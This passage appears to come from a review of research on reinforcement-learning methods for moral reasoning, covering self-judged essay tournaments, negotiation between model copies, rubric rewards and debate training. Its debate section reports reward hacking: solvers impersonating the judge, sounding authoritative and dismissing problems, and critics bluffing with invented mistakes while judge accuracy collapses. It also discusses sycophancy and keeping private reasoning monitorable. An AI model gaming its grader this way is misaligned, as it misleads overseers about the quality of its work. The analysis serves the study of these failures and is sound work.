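Finally, the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. The difference is the answer's advantage, and the method is called leave-one-out because the average leaves out the answer itself:

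Aᵢ = rᵢ − average of the other rewards.

Suppose there are four answers instead of eight, with rewards of 0.9, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.7. The last three rewards average −0.3, so the first answer has an advantage of 0.9 − (−0.3) = 1.2. The others have advantages of about 0.27, −0.53 and −0.93. Training makes answers like the first two more likely and answers like the last two less likely.

Adding the same amount to every reward would leave these advantages unchanged. The best of eight bad arguments can therefore get as large an advantage as the best of eight good ones, and the formula doesn't measure whether the arguments are improving overall. Similarly, the length penalty discourages an answer from being longer than the other seven, but doesn't discourage all eight from getting longer together.

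The researchers also masked the private thinking, so training directly adjusted only how the model wrote its visible answers. Without this masking, rewards can teach a model to write thoughts that look good, which makes the thoughts less useful for monitoring the model. The training went through the prompts twice, in 48 updates, with a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

### How good the judge was

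A policy that judges itself learns whatever its judge rewards, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared the judge's judgments with people's. They used 15,000 pairs of short arguments from a collection by Shai Gretz and colleagues, who had asked crowdworkers whether they would recommend that a friend use each argument in a speech, regardless of their own opinion.

When the untrained 4B judge made the same choice in both orders, it chose the argument people preferred 78.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 93.3 per cent where people's preference was strongest and fell to 55.0 per cent where they hardly preferred either argument. But the judge reached no stable decision on 33.5 per cent of the pairs, so it reliably chose the argument people preferred in about 52 of every 100 pairs and the other argument in about 14. The 31B model was about as accurate when it decided (80.4 per cent), but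 it failed to reach a stable decision on only 10.7 per cent of the pairs.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that their judge rates argument quality like human annotators. That is fair for clear cases and short arguments, but the policy's essays averaged several hundred words, and nobody checked the judge against people on those. The researchers also found that a judge agreed with three argumentation experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but this was the 31B model, which was never the judge in training. Even perfect agreement with the crowdworkers wouldn't have made the judge good at ethics, because a good argument can support the wrong side.

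The judge also changed during training, because it was the same model as the policy. Its accuracy did not change on pairs it could decide both before and after training. But the share of pairs it left undecided rose from 33.5 to 47.3 per cent, mostly because its choice depended more often on the order in which each pair was presented. The rewards therefore probably became noisier as training went on.

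### More "must", less "because"

The researchers measured 101 features of the policy's essays, such as headings and sentence length, to see what it had learned to write. They compared essays from its second pass through the prompts with those from its first, so the results leave out some of what it learned early on.

"Must" and "should" became 24 per cent more common in Kantian essays and 49 per cent more common in essays on care ethics. Part of this increase remained after the researchers corrected for the essays' growing length. Sentences became shorter, and bullet points and bold type replaced headings and numbered lists. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. In an essay on executions from early in the training, the policy wrote that a person has unconditional worth "because it is a rational agent". In an essay on the same dilemma near the end, it wrote that "we must move beyond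 sentimentality or utilitarian calculus".

In the café case, the policy might have started with "You could speak to Martin first, because he may not realise how much Ruth stands to lose." By the end it might have written "You must speak to Martin today. If he refuses, you must tell Ruth." The second version is easier to act on, but it leaves out the reason for speaking to Martin first.

The judge had rewarded this style. Among the features that changed consistently, "must" and "should" were most strongly associated with high reward. Most of the other features with a clear link to the reward also shifted in the direction the judge preferred. The prompt asked for a clear recommendation, and an essay that makes one will tend to contain "should", so the judge's preference isn't necessarily a mistake.

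The missing words are also weak evidence of worse reasoning. Someone can give a reason without "because", as in "You must tell Ruth. She could never earn that money back." The decline of "though" and "even if" is more worrying, because people often use these words to concede a point to the other side, which is part of weighing the two sides. But "may" and "might" became more common with every theory except Kantian ethics, so the policy hadn't simply turned dogmatic.

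The evidence is mixed on the obvious explanation, that rhetoric swayed the judge. On the human arguments, the small judge's overall choice matched its choice for rhetoric more often than its choices for logic or dialectic. On the policy's own essays, the judge's overall choice followed its choice for dialectic most closely and its choice for rhetoric least. But the judge itself made all of these choices, and a judge that favors firm answers may also rate them better at resolving the issue, which counts as dialectic.

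The average essay grew from 780 to 1,078 words, while the private thinking shrank from 392 to 265. The length penalty allowed this because the essays all grew together. The judge on its own favoured longer essays, but the penalty cancelled this preference within each group. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues therefore regard the growth as a side effect of the new style and of the masking, which let training directly change only the visible answer.

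### Firmer verdicts, similar judgment

The researchers then gave the model three tests that it hadn't trained on. MoralChoice checks whether a model's verdict changes when the options are reordered, ELEPHANT measures how readily a model goes along with the user, and MORABLES tests whether it can identify the moral of a fable. The last column of the table shows results for the original model with four carefully chosen examples in its prompt instead of training.

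| Measure | Before training | After training | Four chosen examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation flips in ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Framing acceptance | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Indirect answers | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Correct morals of fables | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable test |

After training, the order of the options affected the verdict less than half as often. The model also recognised slightly more of the ambiguous cases as ambiguous (19.1 per cent, up from 16.0), so it hadn't become more consistent by ignoring difficulty. It hedged far less when it gave advice.

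But it was about as likely as before to tell both sides of a quarrel that they had done nothing wrong. It also accepted slightly more of the questionable assumptions in users' posts and chose the right moral for fewer fables.

The measured rate of framing acceptance depends heavily on which model grades the answers. When each version of the model graded its own answers, the original found the fault in 5.2 per cent of them. The 31B model graded the same answers and found the fault in 54.3 per cent of the original model's and 58.6 per cent of the trained model's. Both sets of grades show a small increase after training, but they differ on whether the fault is rare or affects most answers.

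De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premises to build on are those in the prompt. The training prompts may also have encouraged the policy to rely on these premises. Each prompt supplied a dilemma, two competing values and a theory, and the policy was supposed to accept them all, so it had no chance to practise questioning a premise. The researchers haven't tested whether the policy accepts the prompt's framing more often as it becomes more decisive during training.

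### Two variations

The researchers repeated the training twice, changing one feature each time. In the first variation they stopped masking the private thinking, and in the second they replaced the dilemmas from novels with ones a model had invented.

Both variations reduced presentation flips about as much as the main run. They also produced much of the same style, especially the variation with invented dilemmas, so the "musts" didn't come from nineteenth-century prose. The reward is a more likely source, because all three runs used it.

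Moral sycophancy was worse in both variations than in the main run, by 3.7 points without masking and 4.6 points with invented dilemmas. The researchers don't credit masking or good novels for the difference, because their rule was to credit a feature only if removing it changed the result and the other variation didn't. They trained each version only once, so when two unrelated changes both seem to make things worse, the main run may have done well by chance.

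Training the thinking as well made the model think at greater length, but it accepted users' framing more often than the model from the main run, by 5.8 points on its own count and 6.6 on the 31B model's. It did recover about two of the three points the main run had lost on the fables.

Masking also had a drawback. In the main run, which used masking, the word overlap between the visible answer and the private thinking gradually fell by 35 per cent, whereas without masking it hardly changed. Two texts can give the same reasons in different words. But if the answers also drifted from the thinking in substance, people who read only the answer would learn less about how the model reached its verdict.

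### Four examples instead of training

The researchers compared training with putting examples in the prompt to see whether training had taught the model something new or only brought out what it could already do. The examples for MoralChoice were verdicts that stayed the same under different framings, and those for ELEPHANT were answers that weren't sycophantic.

With these examples, the untrained model beat the trained one on presentation flips, moral sycophancy and directness, so the halving of presentation flips is not evidence of a new moral skill. Even arbitrary examples made the verdicts more consistent, so much of the original inconsistency probably came from the model's uncertainty about how to answer this kind of question.

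The examples had serious side effects, though. Framing acceptance rose to 29.0 per cent with the chosen examples and to 81.4 per cent with arbitrary ones. With arbitrary examples, the model also declared 103 of the 587 easy moral questions impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without examples and 3 after training. The trained model handled these easy questions better than the model prompted with either set of examples, so training had a benefit that a few examples didn't provide.

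### What "consistency is not validity" means here

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that consistency is not validity, because training can make verdicts more consistent without improving moral judgment. The general point was clear without an experiment, but their results show that this happened in a plausible attempt to improve moral judgment. Someone who tested the trained model only by swapping the options would have concluded that the method worked.

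However, their labels are somewhat misleading, because moral sycophancy, which they count as a measure of validity, is also a kind of consistency. As *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* points out, a model can side with both parties only if its moral judgments are inconsistent. It would be more exact to say that the model's verdicts became less sensitive to the order of the options but remained about as sensitive to who was telling the story. That leaves framing acceptance and the fables as the evidence for the argument about validity.

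The word "pliable" in the study's title applies to the original model as well as the trained one. After training, moral sycophancy fell by 1.3 points, and framing acceptance rose by 2.3 or 4.3 points depending on the judge. These numbers support the claim that training failed to make the model more independent of its users. They give much weaker support to the claim that training made it less independent.

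The benchmarks themselves are open to dispute. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* found that 52 per cent of ELEPHANT's rewritten posts lost important details when a model retold the conflict from the other side. In such a pair, excusing both narrators may be the right answer. Using only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 points, but much of it remained. The unfaithful pairs set a minimum measured rate that training could not reduce, and they may have hidden part of any improvement.

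Gemma's rate was not unusual. In the final version of *ELEPHANT*, eleven models excused both sides in 48 per cent of cases on average. The rate also depends on how people access a model. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, a DeepSeek model excused both sides in 82.3 per cent of cases through the developer interface, but in 43.0 per cent through the public chatbot. This difference matters little when comparing one model before and after training, but it makes the 44 per cent figure a poor guide to what users would experience.

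The fables measure something different from moral judgment. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) found in *MORABLES* that scores rose mainly with model size, and that models built for reasoning had no clear advantage. After people tried the questions, the researchers had to replace the moral or one of the wrong options for 152 of the 709 fables, which shows how often more than one lesson seemed to fit. When they tested the same model several times, its score typically varied by about a point or less, so Gemma's 3.1-point drop is probably more than noise. But the drop could mean that Gemma had become worse at reading stories or had forgotten some famous morals, and neither would make it a worse adviser about Ruth.

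Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, in *Position*, distinguish six kinds of moral consistency and argue that each has justified exceptions, provided that the model makes its reasons clear. But it is hard to think of a good reason for a verdict to depend on which option comes first, so the reduction in presentation flips looks like a small improvement.

The most serious limits concern the training. The researchers used one small model, and their error margins reflect the choice of test questions, not how much the results would vary if they trained the model again. The same divergence appeared in all three runs, which makes a fluke less likely. But all three used the same weak judge, which left a third of human arguments undecided at the start and nearly half by the end. A larger model might have detected omissions that this one missed. A judge with separate, fixed weights would at least not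 have become less stable during training. Because no run used such a judge, the experiment can't show whether the new style came from self-judgment or from rewarding argument quality in general.

The training task was also quite different from the tests. The policy practised writing philosophical essays from an assigned point of view, and the researchers then tested it on Reddit quarrels and cases involving talking animals. Practice at defending an assigned position may improve a model's arguments without improving its judgment. A fairer test of whether good arguments lead to good judgment would let the policy choose its own verdict and deduct points for leaving out an important fact.

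None of the tests measured the moral reasoning in the trained model's arguments, and no person rated them, so we don't know whether the essays identified more or fewer of the relevant considerations after training. Asking people which essays they agreed with wouldn't settle this, because *A moral Turing test* found that the length of a moral justification and words such as "lives" and "save" influenced whether people agreed with it. People also agreed less when they believed that an AI had written the justification. Blind grading by experts, with differences in style removed, would be a better test.

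## Training with negotiation or fixed moral criteria

In the tournament that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran, the model wrote each essay alone and never had to answer an objection. A model that negotiates has to answer objections, because the other side can reject its proposal. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model to settle moral dilemmas by bargaining with a copy of itself. Other researchers have trained models without an opponent, rewarding answers that meet criteria fixed in advance.

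### Two copies and a deadline

Anantaprayoon and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, and had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, write 1,100 dilemmas. Thirty per cent come from professional life, 40 per cent from personal relationships, and the rest from everyday etiquette. In one, which is almost the same as the café case, your best friend admits to cheating on a partner who is also your close friend, and you have to decide whether to keep the secret.

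In each negotiation, the two copies get opposed goals from a list of 25 pairs. Some pairs involve values, such as complete openness versus sharing information only with those who need to know. Others are closer to matters of taste, such as a formal business memo versus a friendly conversation.

Each copy proposes solutions that serve its own goal while considering the other's. After every round, in which each copy takes one turn, GPT-4o-mini checks whether they have agreed on one concrete plan. Vague principles don't count, and neither does one side giving in unwillingly. Once they agree, the first copy writes up the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they haven't agreed after seven rounds, the reward is 0.

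The copies negotiate each dilemma eight times. As in the tournament, the algorithm reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. Here it also divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. It trains the model only on the dialogue, not the final write-up, because the researchers wanted to improve the bargaining. The second copy stays fixed during the update, and later negotiations use a fresh copy of the improved model.

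### Faster agreement, modest gains

On dilemmas not used in training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The lowest of the eight scores rose from about 1.6 to 3.9. Since some negotiations scored close to 5 early on, training mainly eliminated the low-scoring ones.

A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the final answers of the original model, the one trained by negotiation, and one trained alone. The model trained alone had been trained on everyday planning tasks, such as organising a family holiday, and had scored its own answers. GPT-5.2 saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers left out pairs where its choice changed with the order. The table shows how often it preferred the answer from the first model named. In each cell, the first number is for answers generated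 by always choosing the most likely next token, and the second is for answers generated with some randomness.

| Comparison | Collective Agency, conflict tasks | Collective Agency, open-ended tasks | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation vs original | 59.4% / 62.2% | 51.8% / 63.4% | 57.1% / 63.0% |
| Negotiation vs trained alone | 49.1% / 51.4% | 38.4% / 40.4% | 67.7% / 72.8% |
| Trained alone vs original | 62.6% / 58.0% | 68.9% / 68.7% | 39.8% / 41.8% |

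The gains over the original model are modest, and the 57.1 per cent figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points over three runs. The advantage in conflict resolution over the model trained alone is clearer, but the two models also differed in their training tasks and in who scored them. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of negotiating from that of practising on dilemmas.

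General abilities hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 85.5 to 85.9 per cent on following instructions and fell from 28.6 to 26.6 per cent on difficult science questions. On two mathematics competitions, it rose from 28.3 to 30.5 per cent and from 20.0 to 21.7 per cent. Each competition has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds over three percentage points.

### What the score measures

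The reward measures Collective Agency, an objective that the same research group promotes. *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "the infinite expansion of agency across spacetime" and divides it into knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Here power means being able to carry out your intentions, and vitality means being able to renew yourself, grow and endure.

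Some of this fits good advice. Ruth can't make an informed choice about her savings without knowing about the bankruptcy, so warning her increases her agency. But promises have no obvious place among the four parts. An answer that recommends breaking your promise to Martin for a good reason could get the same score as one that doesn't mention the promise.

On the conflict tasks in the table, GPT-5.2 preferred the model trained alone to the original for Collective Agency, but preferred the original for conflict resolution. A higher Collective Agency score therefore doesn't guarantee more useful advice, even according to the same judge.

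GPT-4o-mini was also a noisy judge. When GPT-5.2, a better judge, rescored 100 of the negotiations with the same instructions, the two gave the same score only 28 per cent of the time, and their scores correlated at 0.24. The researchers reply that training needs only the right ranking, and that GPT-5.2's average score rose with GPT-4o-mini's. For negotiations that GPT-4o-mini had scored 2, 3, 4 and 5, GPT-5.2's averages were 2.00, 3.22, 3.42 and 3.58. But by the end of training the average reward was about 4.6, so it depended largely on the difference between a 4 and a 5, and GPT-5.2's averages for those two groups differed by only 0.16 points.

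A failed negotiation can also hide differences in quality. Suppose seven of the eight negotiations end in the same poor compromise, worth 2 points, and the eighth fails. After the adjustment, each compromise has an advantage of about 0.38 and the failure about −2.65. If the seven had found an excellent plan worth 5 points, the advantages would be the same. This probably didn't distort training much, since only about 3 per cent of negotiations failed, but with harder dilemmas the effect could be large.

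### A deal that fails both friends

Suppose one copy has to protect Martin's secret and the other has to protect Ruth. After two rounds they agree that you will tell Ruth the café has had a slow season and suggest that she invest only half her savings. The plan passes the check for agreement because both copies accept it and you could carry it out. But you would be hinting at what Martin told you in confidence, and Ruth would still lose half her savings. You could at least protect her by telling her everything, or keep your promise by saying nothing.

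If one copy insists on a full warning, the negotiation may run out of rounds and receive no reward, even if a full warning was right. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may be a sign of "premature compromise", but they didn't measure how well the final plans served each side.

Some compromises are good. Giving Martin until Friday to tell Ruth himself respects the promise and still protects her, because you will warn her if he doesn't. In the published example from the trained model, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. The model's answer is to guide the client towards a voluntary confession, on the grounds that this ensures the innocent person's release without compromising either duty. But the answer includes no fallback if the client refuses, which is when the therapist has to choose between the two duties.

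The original model's answer had no such plan either. It suggested disclosing the truth anonymously through a legal intermediary. GPT-5.2 rated the trained model's answer higher and marked the original's down for promising too much about the prisoner's release, though both answers promised release. GPT-4o-mini's scoring instructions may have encouraged such promises. They describe ideal solutions as ones in which "everyone wins more", which may be impossible in a genuine dilemma.

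Other researchers have used agreement as a training signal on different kinds of questions. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes rewarding models for giving the answer that most of them reach after a discussion, which makes sense if the majority is usually right. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model rewarded only for agreeing with itself on 64 multiple-choice questions mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. Anantaprayoon and colleagues' extra score for the plan makes such empty agreement less likely.

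What a model learns from negotiating also depends on what it is rewarded for. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model rewarded for its economic gains learned sophisticated persuasion and secured more than twice as much of the surplus as some much larger models. This skill would help Martin's side, but it wouldn't make the deal fair to Ruth.

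### Rewards from a rubric

A rubric removes the need for an opponent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on *MoReBench*, the collection of dilemmas with criteria written by experts. The reward was the weighted share of good points that an answer made, minus the weighted share of faults that it committed:

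r = (weight of good points made / weight of all good points) − (weight of faults committed / weight of all faults).

This reward is harsher than the benchmark's own score. For example, the earlier advice to give Martin until Friday but lie to Ruth about how you found out earned 5 of the 8 points for good features and had the only fault on the list. Its reward is therefore 5/8 − 1, or −0.375, whereas its benchmark score would have been 50 out of 100.

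Using GPT-5 to grade every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a smaller judge model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to imitate its grades. The smaller model's grades matched GPT-5's 87 per cent of the time on practical dilemmas, but only 69 per cent on questions that require reasoning under a named ethical theory.

The researchers expected moral questions to suit FlowRL, an algorithm designed to preserve a variety of high-scoring answers, because several answers to a dilemma may be defensible. But DAPO, a standard method that pursues only the highest reward, did better. On the practical dilemmas, DAPO raised the Qwen model's score from 0.37 to 0.67 and the Llama model's from 0.44 to 0.69, while FlowRL reached 0.60 and 0.61. On the questions about theories, DAPO raised Qwen's score from 0.45 to 0.76 and Llama's from 0.49 to 0.74.

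These large gains may not carry over to new cases. Zhang and colleagues don't describe separate training and test dilemmas for the two models, so some of the improvement may come from learning to satisfy particular rubrics. The scores also rose as much on the theory questions, where the judge was much less reliable, as on the practical ones.

The answers became very similar. In one dilemma, a fashion company offers a blogger career opportunities in return for praising a bad dress. All six published answers, from three different algorithms, describe the situation, list the pros and cons of two options, and recommend writing an honest but constructive review and speaking privately to the company. In the café case, a model that has learned this template would suggest speaking privately to Martin and being tactfully honest with Ruth. That might be good advice, but the model could repeat it even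 after Martin has refused to talk.

Zhang and colleagues compared high-scoring answers to moral and mathematical questions and found that the moral ones were more alike in meaning. They conclude that moral training doesn't necessarily need algorithms that encourage diversity. But they illustrate this with only six pairs of questions, and the answers may be alike because the rubrics reward the same points, not because good moral reasoning always leads to the same answer. Zhu and Lazar's objection that many of the criteria are too narrow matters even more in training than in testing, because training on a criterion that accepts only one solution teaches the model to stop giving other good answers, rather than just scoring them lower.

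A rising rubric score doesn't prove that a model's answers are getting better, because the model can also learn its grader's quirks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies this form of reward hacking, where scores rise while answers get worse, in experiments on medical questions. But in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the improvement from rubric training held up when two judges that never saw the rubric graded the answers. However, those judges had a reference answer to compare with, which nobody can supply for Ruth.

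### Training in one ethical theory

Developers can also choose the moral theory themselves and reward a model for following it. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried this with utilitarianism, deontology (the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences) and virtue ethics. For each theory, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through 680 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice and chose one of two actions in each. Its choices became the answer key.

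An and Du trained a separate version of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, for each theory. They kept only the 171 scenarios on which the theories disagreed, using 119 for reinforcement learning and 50 others for the test. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the action that matched the theory, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points.

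With the limit, a wrong choice full of keywords earns at most 1 point, less than a right choice with none. But the algorithm compares four answers to the same scenario. If all four choose the right action, their scores differ only because of keywords, and the model learns to use more of them. If "welfare" is on the utilitarian list, for example, an answer that recommends warning Ruth for the sake of everyone's welfare would score higher than one that gives the same advice because she can't replace the money.

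The test prompts did not name a theory, so the models had to apply what they had learned without being told to. The score for utilitarian choices rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the score for deontological choices from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement. The model had already scored 0.586 for virtue ethics before training, and An and Du suspect that training had little effect because of this initial preference.

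The scores are not percentages of correct choices. To calculate them, An and Du first found how often a model's choices matched each theory, then converted these rates s into scores that add up to 1:

score for theory f = e^(s_f/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over the three theories).

The smaller the constant τ, the more the formula exaggerates differences. With τ = 0.1, for example, a model that matched utilitarianism in 80 per cent of cases and the other two theories in 40 per cent each would score about 0.965. An and Du also reported each model's best score during training, measured on the test scenarios themselves. For deontology, the score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

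Still, the utilitarian result is good evidence that a small model can learn a pattern of moral choices and apply it to scenarios it hasn't practised on. Those scenarios all came from the same collection and had the same two-option format, so the result is weaker evidence about open requests for advice. The pattern also depends on Claude's reading of each theory. In one scenario, you face a wounded enemy soldier who can't fight now but soon will, and the "utilitarian" answer is to kill him. Many utilitarians would disagree, since a general rule against killing the wounded probably prevents more suffering. Even a perfect utilitarian model would have learned what utilitarians recommend about Ruth, but not whether to follow their advice.

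### The missing comparison

No study seems to have trained the same model on the same dilemmas, once with arguments it generated itself and once with fixed criteria. We also cannot compare the published gains, because each group used a different measure, close to what its own training had rewarded. For example, one reported a win rate of 63 per cent for conflict resolution and another a rubric score of 0.67.

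*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) compared two moral rewards on the same models. The models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to cheat although both do better by cooperating. In one version, a fixed rule rewarded moral moves. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's written moral reasoning. Both rewards made a 27-billion-parameter model more resistant to pressure to act unethically in short stories. Random rewards did not, so the moral content of the reward mattered.

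But both lowered the model's accuracy on 200 questions from ETHICS from 78.0 to 66.5 per cent, so its changed moral judgments agreed less often with people's. Singh also suspects that rewarding very small models for reasoning teaches them moral language without changing their behaviour. The experiment can't show whether self-generated argument helps, because the model never argued with its opponent, a simple program that copied the model's last move.

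Existing studies show that a model can improve a great deal on a moral measure without an opponent, though they don't rule out that an opponent would help. Some methods combine the two approaches. For example, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite its own advice with a fixed constitution to refer to.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether negotiation itself helps. Researchers could give a model Anantaprayoon and colleagues' 1,100 dilemmas, tell it both sides' goals, and have it write a plan alone, with the same judge scoring the result. If it did worse than the model trained by negotiation, bargaining would have contributed something. Otherwise, the benefit would have come from the dilemmas and the scoring. To find out whether bargaining had improved the model's moral reasoning, they could raise the amount Ruth stands to lose and see whether the advice changes.

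## Debate training on questions with known answers

Researchers have also trained two models with opposing aims to argue before a judge, a setup that neither the essay tournament nor the negotiations used. They have mainly used mathematics problems and reading tests, where they can check against an answer key whether a rising reward reflects better answers or only more success at fooling the judge.

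### Training debaters to win

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tried to make a judge more accurate by training the debaters, with little success. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear gain a year later. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had two copies of a small model debate questions about short stories, with one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge without an opponent didn't raise it.

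The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before training, while the consultant seemed to quote less and mostly repeated itself. However, replying to the opponent seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time in debates and 75 per cent when it read two one-sided cases written independently. Debates with one round of speeches, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as debates with two.

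Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge evidence from both sides. A judge who already knows everything about Martin and Ruth would benefit less. The debaters also had to defend whichever answer they were assigned, so the experiment tested whether the judge chose better, not whether the model's own answers improved.

### A solver, a critic and a fixed judge

Kenton and colleagues tested the model's own answers. They used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and held out half of them for testing. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which can solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The policy initially solved slightly fewer problems than the judge could, but soon solved more. The researchers wanted the policy to be stronger than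 its judge because they expect developers to use existing models as judges when they train stronger ones.

In each exchange, the policy writes a solution and then, acting as the critic, writes a short objection to it. It can reason privately in both roles. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is r, the fraction of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − r. The researchers use the answer key to measure the results, but not in this training.

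They compared this method with two others. In one, the judge assessed the solution without hearing from a critic. In the other, an automatic checker rewarded solutions that matched the answer key, which shows roughly how well the policy could do with a perfect judge. On the test problems, accuracy peaked at 72.63 per cent without a critic, 74.74 per cent with one, and 77.30 per cent with the answer key. The critic therefore recovered this share of the gap:

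(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45, or 45 per cent.

The absolute gain is only two points. It comes from three training runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers trained with the answer key only once. They calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate reached the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

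### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

Comparing the peaks is generous to the training without a critic, because its accuracy fell again after the peak while its reward kept rising.

To see what was happening to the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth. If TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts, then

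MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. In an invented example, 75 of 100 solutions are right both early and late in training.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 70 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 10 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
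| Solver's average reward | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.17 |

The solver gets no more problems right, but its reward rises by 0.17 because it has learned to get its wrong answers accepted. The share of correct verdicts falls only from 85 to 76 per cent, but the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) shows that the judge can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones any more.

In the real experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. With the critic, the solver's accuracy also levelled off near its peak. For moral questions, this stability would be more valuable than a slightly higher peak, because developers who can't tell when accuracy peaks need a method that still works if they train for too long.

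Some of this stability may come from slower learning, which could delay reward hacking by itself. Kenton and colleagues made the updates four times smaller in debate training to keep the two roles in balance, and only half of each batch trained the solver's solutions. A run without a critic but with equally small updates would have been a useful comparison.

Without a critic, the solver also learned to write as though the judge had already approved its work, to sound authoritative, and to dismiss some problems as flawed. Well before the end of training, nearly all its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its weights hadn't changed. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts, but it didn't impersonate the judge or a critic.

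Tricks like these may carry over easily to new problems. When the researchers trained the policy on only a fifth of the problems, it had much more trouble applying its mathematical skills to new ones, but its ability to convince the judge suffered less. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses whatever the problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If moral training works the same way, a style of arguing that persuades a judge about friends' secrets could also persuade it about organ transplants, even if the model has learned nothing about either.

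### The critic can fool the judge too

In early experiments without a word limit, the judge tended to believe long objections, and the critic's objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They solved this by penalising objections over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

A critic may need more than the 150 words allowed to explain a subtle mistake. This could be a particular problem in ethics. For example, it takes longer to explain why Martin's claim to your silence weakens once your silence endangers somebody else than to say "a promise is a promise."

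Even with the limit, the critic did not consistently follow its instruction to confirm correct solutions. It often did early in training, but later it rarely agreed with the solver because it received more reward when the judge voted against the solution. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

The critic was much less honest when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing, including invented mistakes, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy nearly to the level of debate with the normal judge, where a reply had brought no extra benefit. But the replies also became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations.

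The researchers think a dishonest critic can be acceptable if its attacks force the solver to write better solutions. After training, they would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. But solver and critic share the same weights, so the policy that gives you advice about Ruth would also have practised misleading a judge. The researchers measured how well the policy solved mathematics problems, not whether this practice affected its honesty elsewhere.

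An accurate critic isn't necessarily convincing either. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and rewarded the critic according to the true answers. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because its verdict rarely changed.

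Another experiment gives some reason for optimism. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. It did at first, but training soon raised its accuracy to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. They suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. On a moral question, though, if the judge has the wrong view, defending the judge's mistake could be the easier way to win.

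They also tried a method without a critic, in which the judge chose the better of two solutions. The policy exploited this judge even faster than it exploited a judge that assessed a single solution. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used such comparisons in their tournament of moral essays. Their judge read each pair in both orders, but that doesn't protect against a preference for a confident tone.

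### Better answers, worse verdicts

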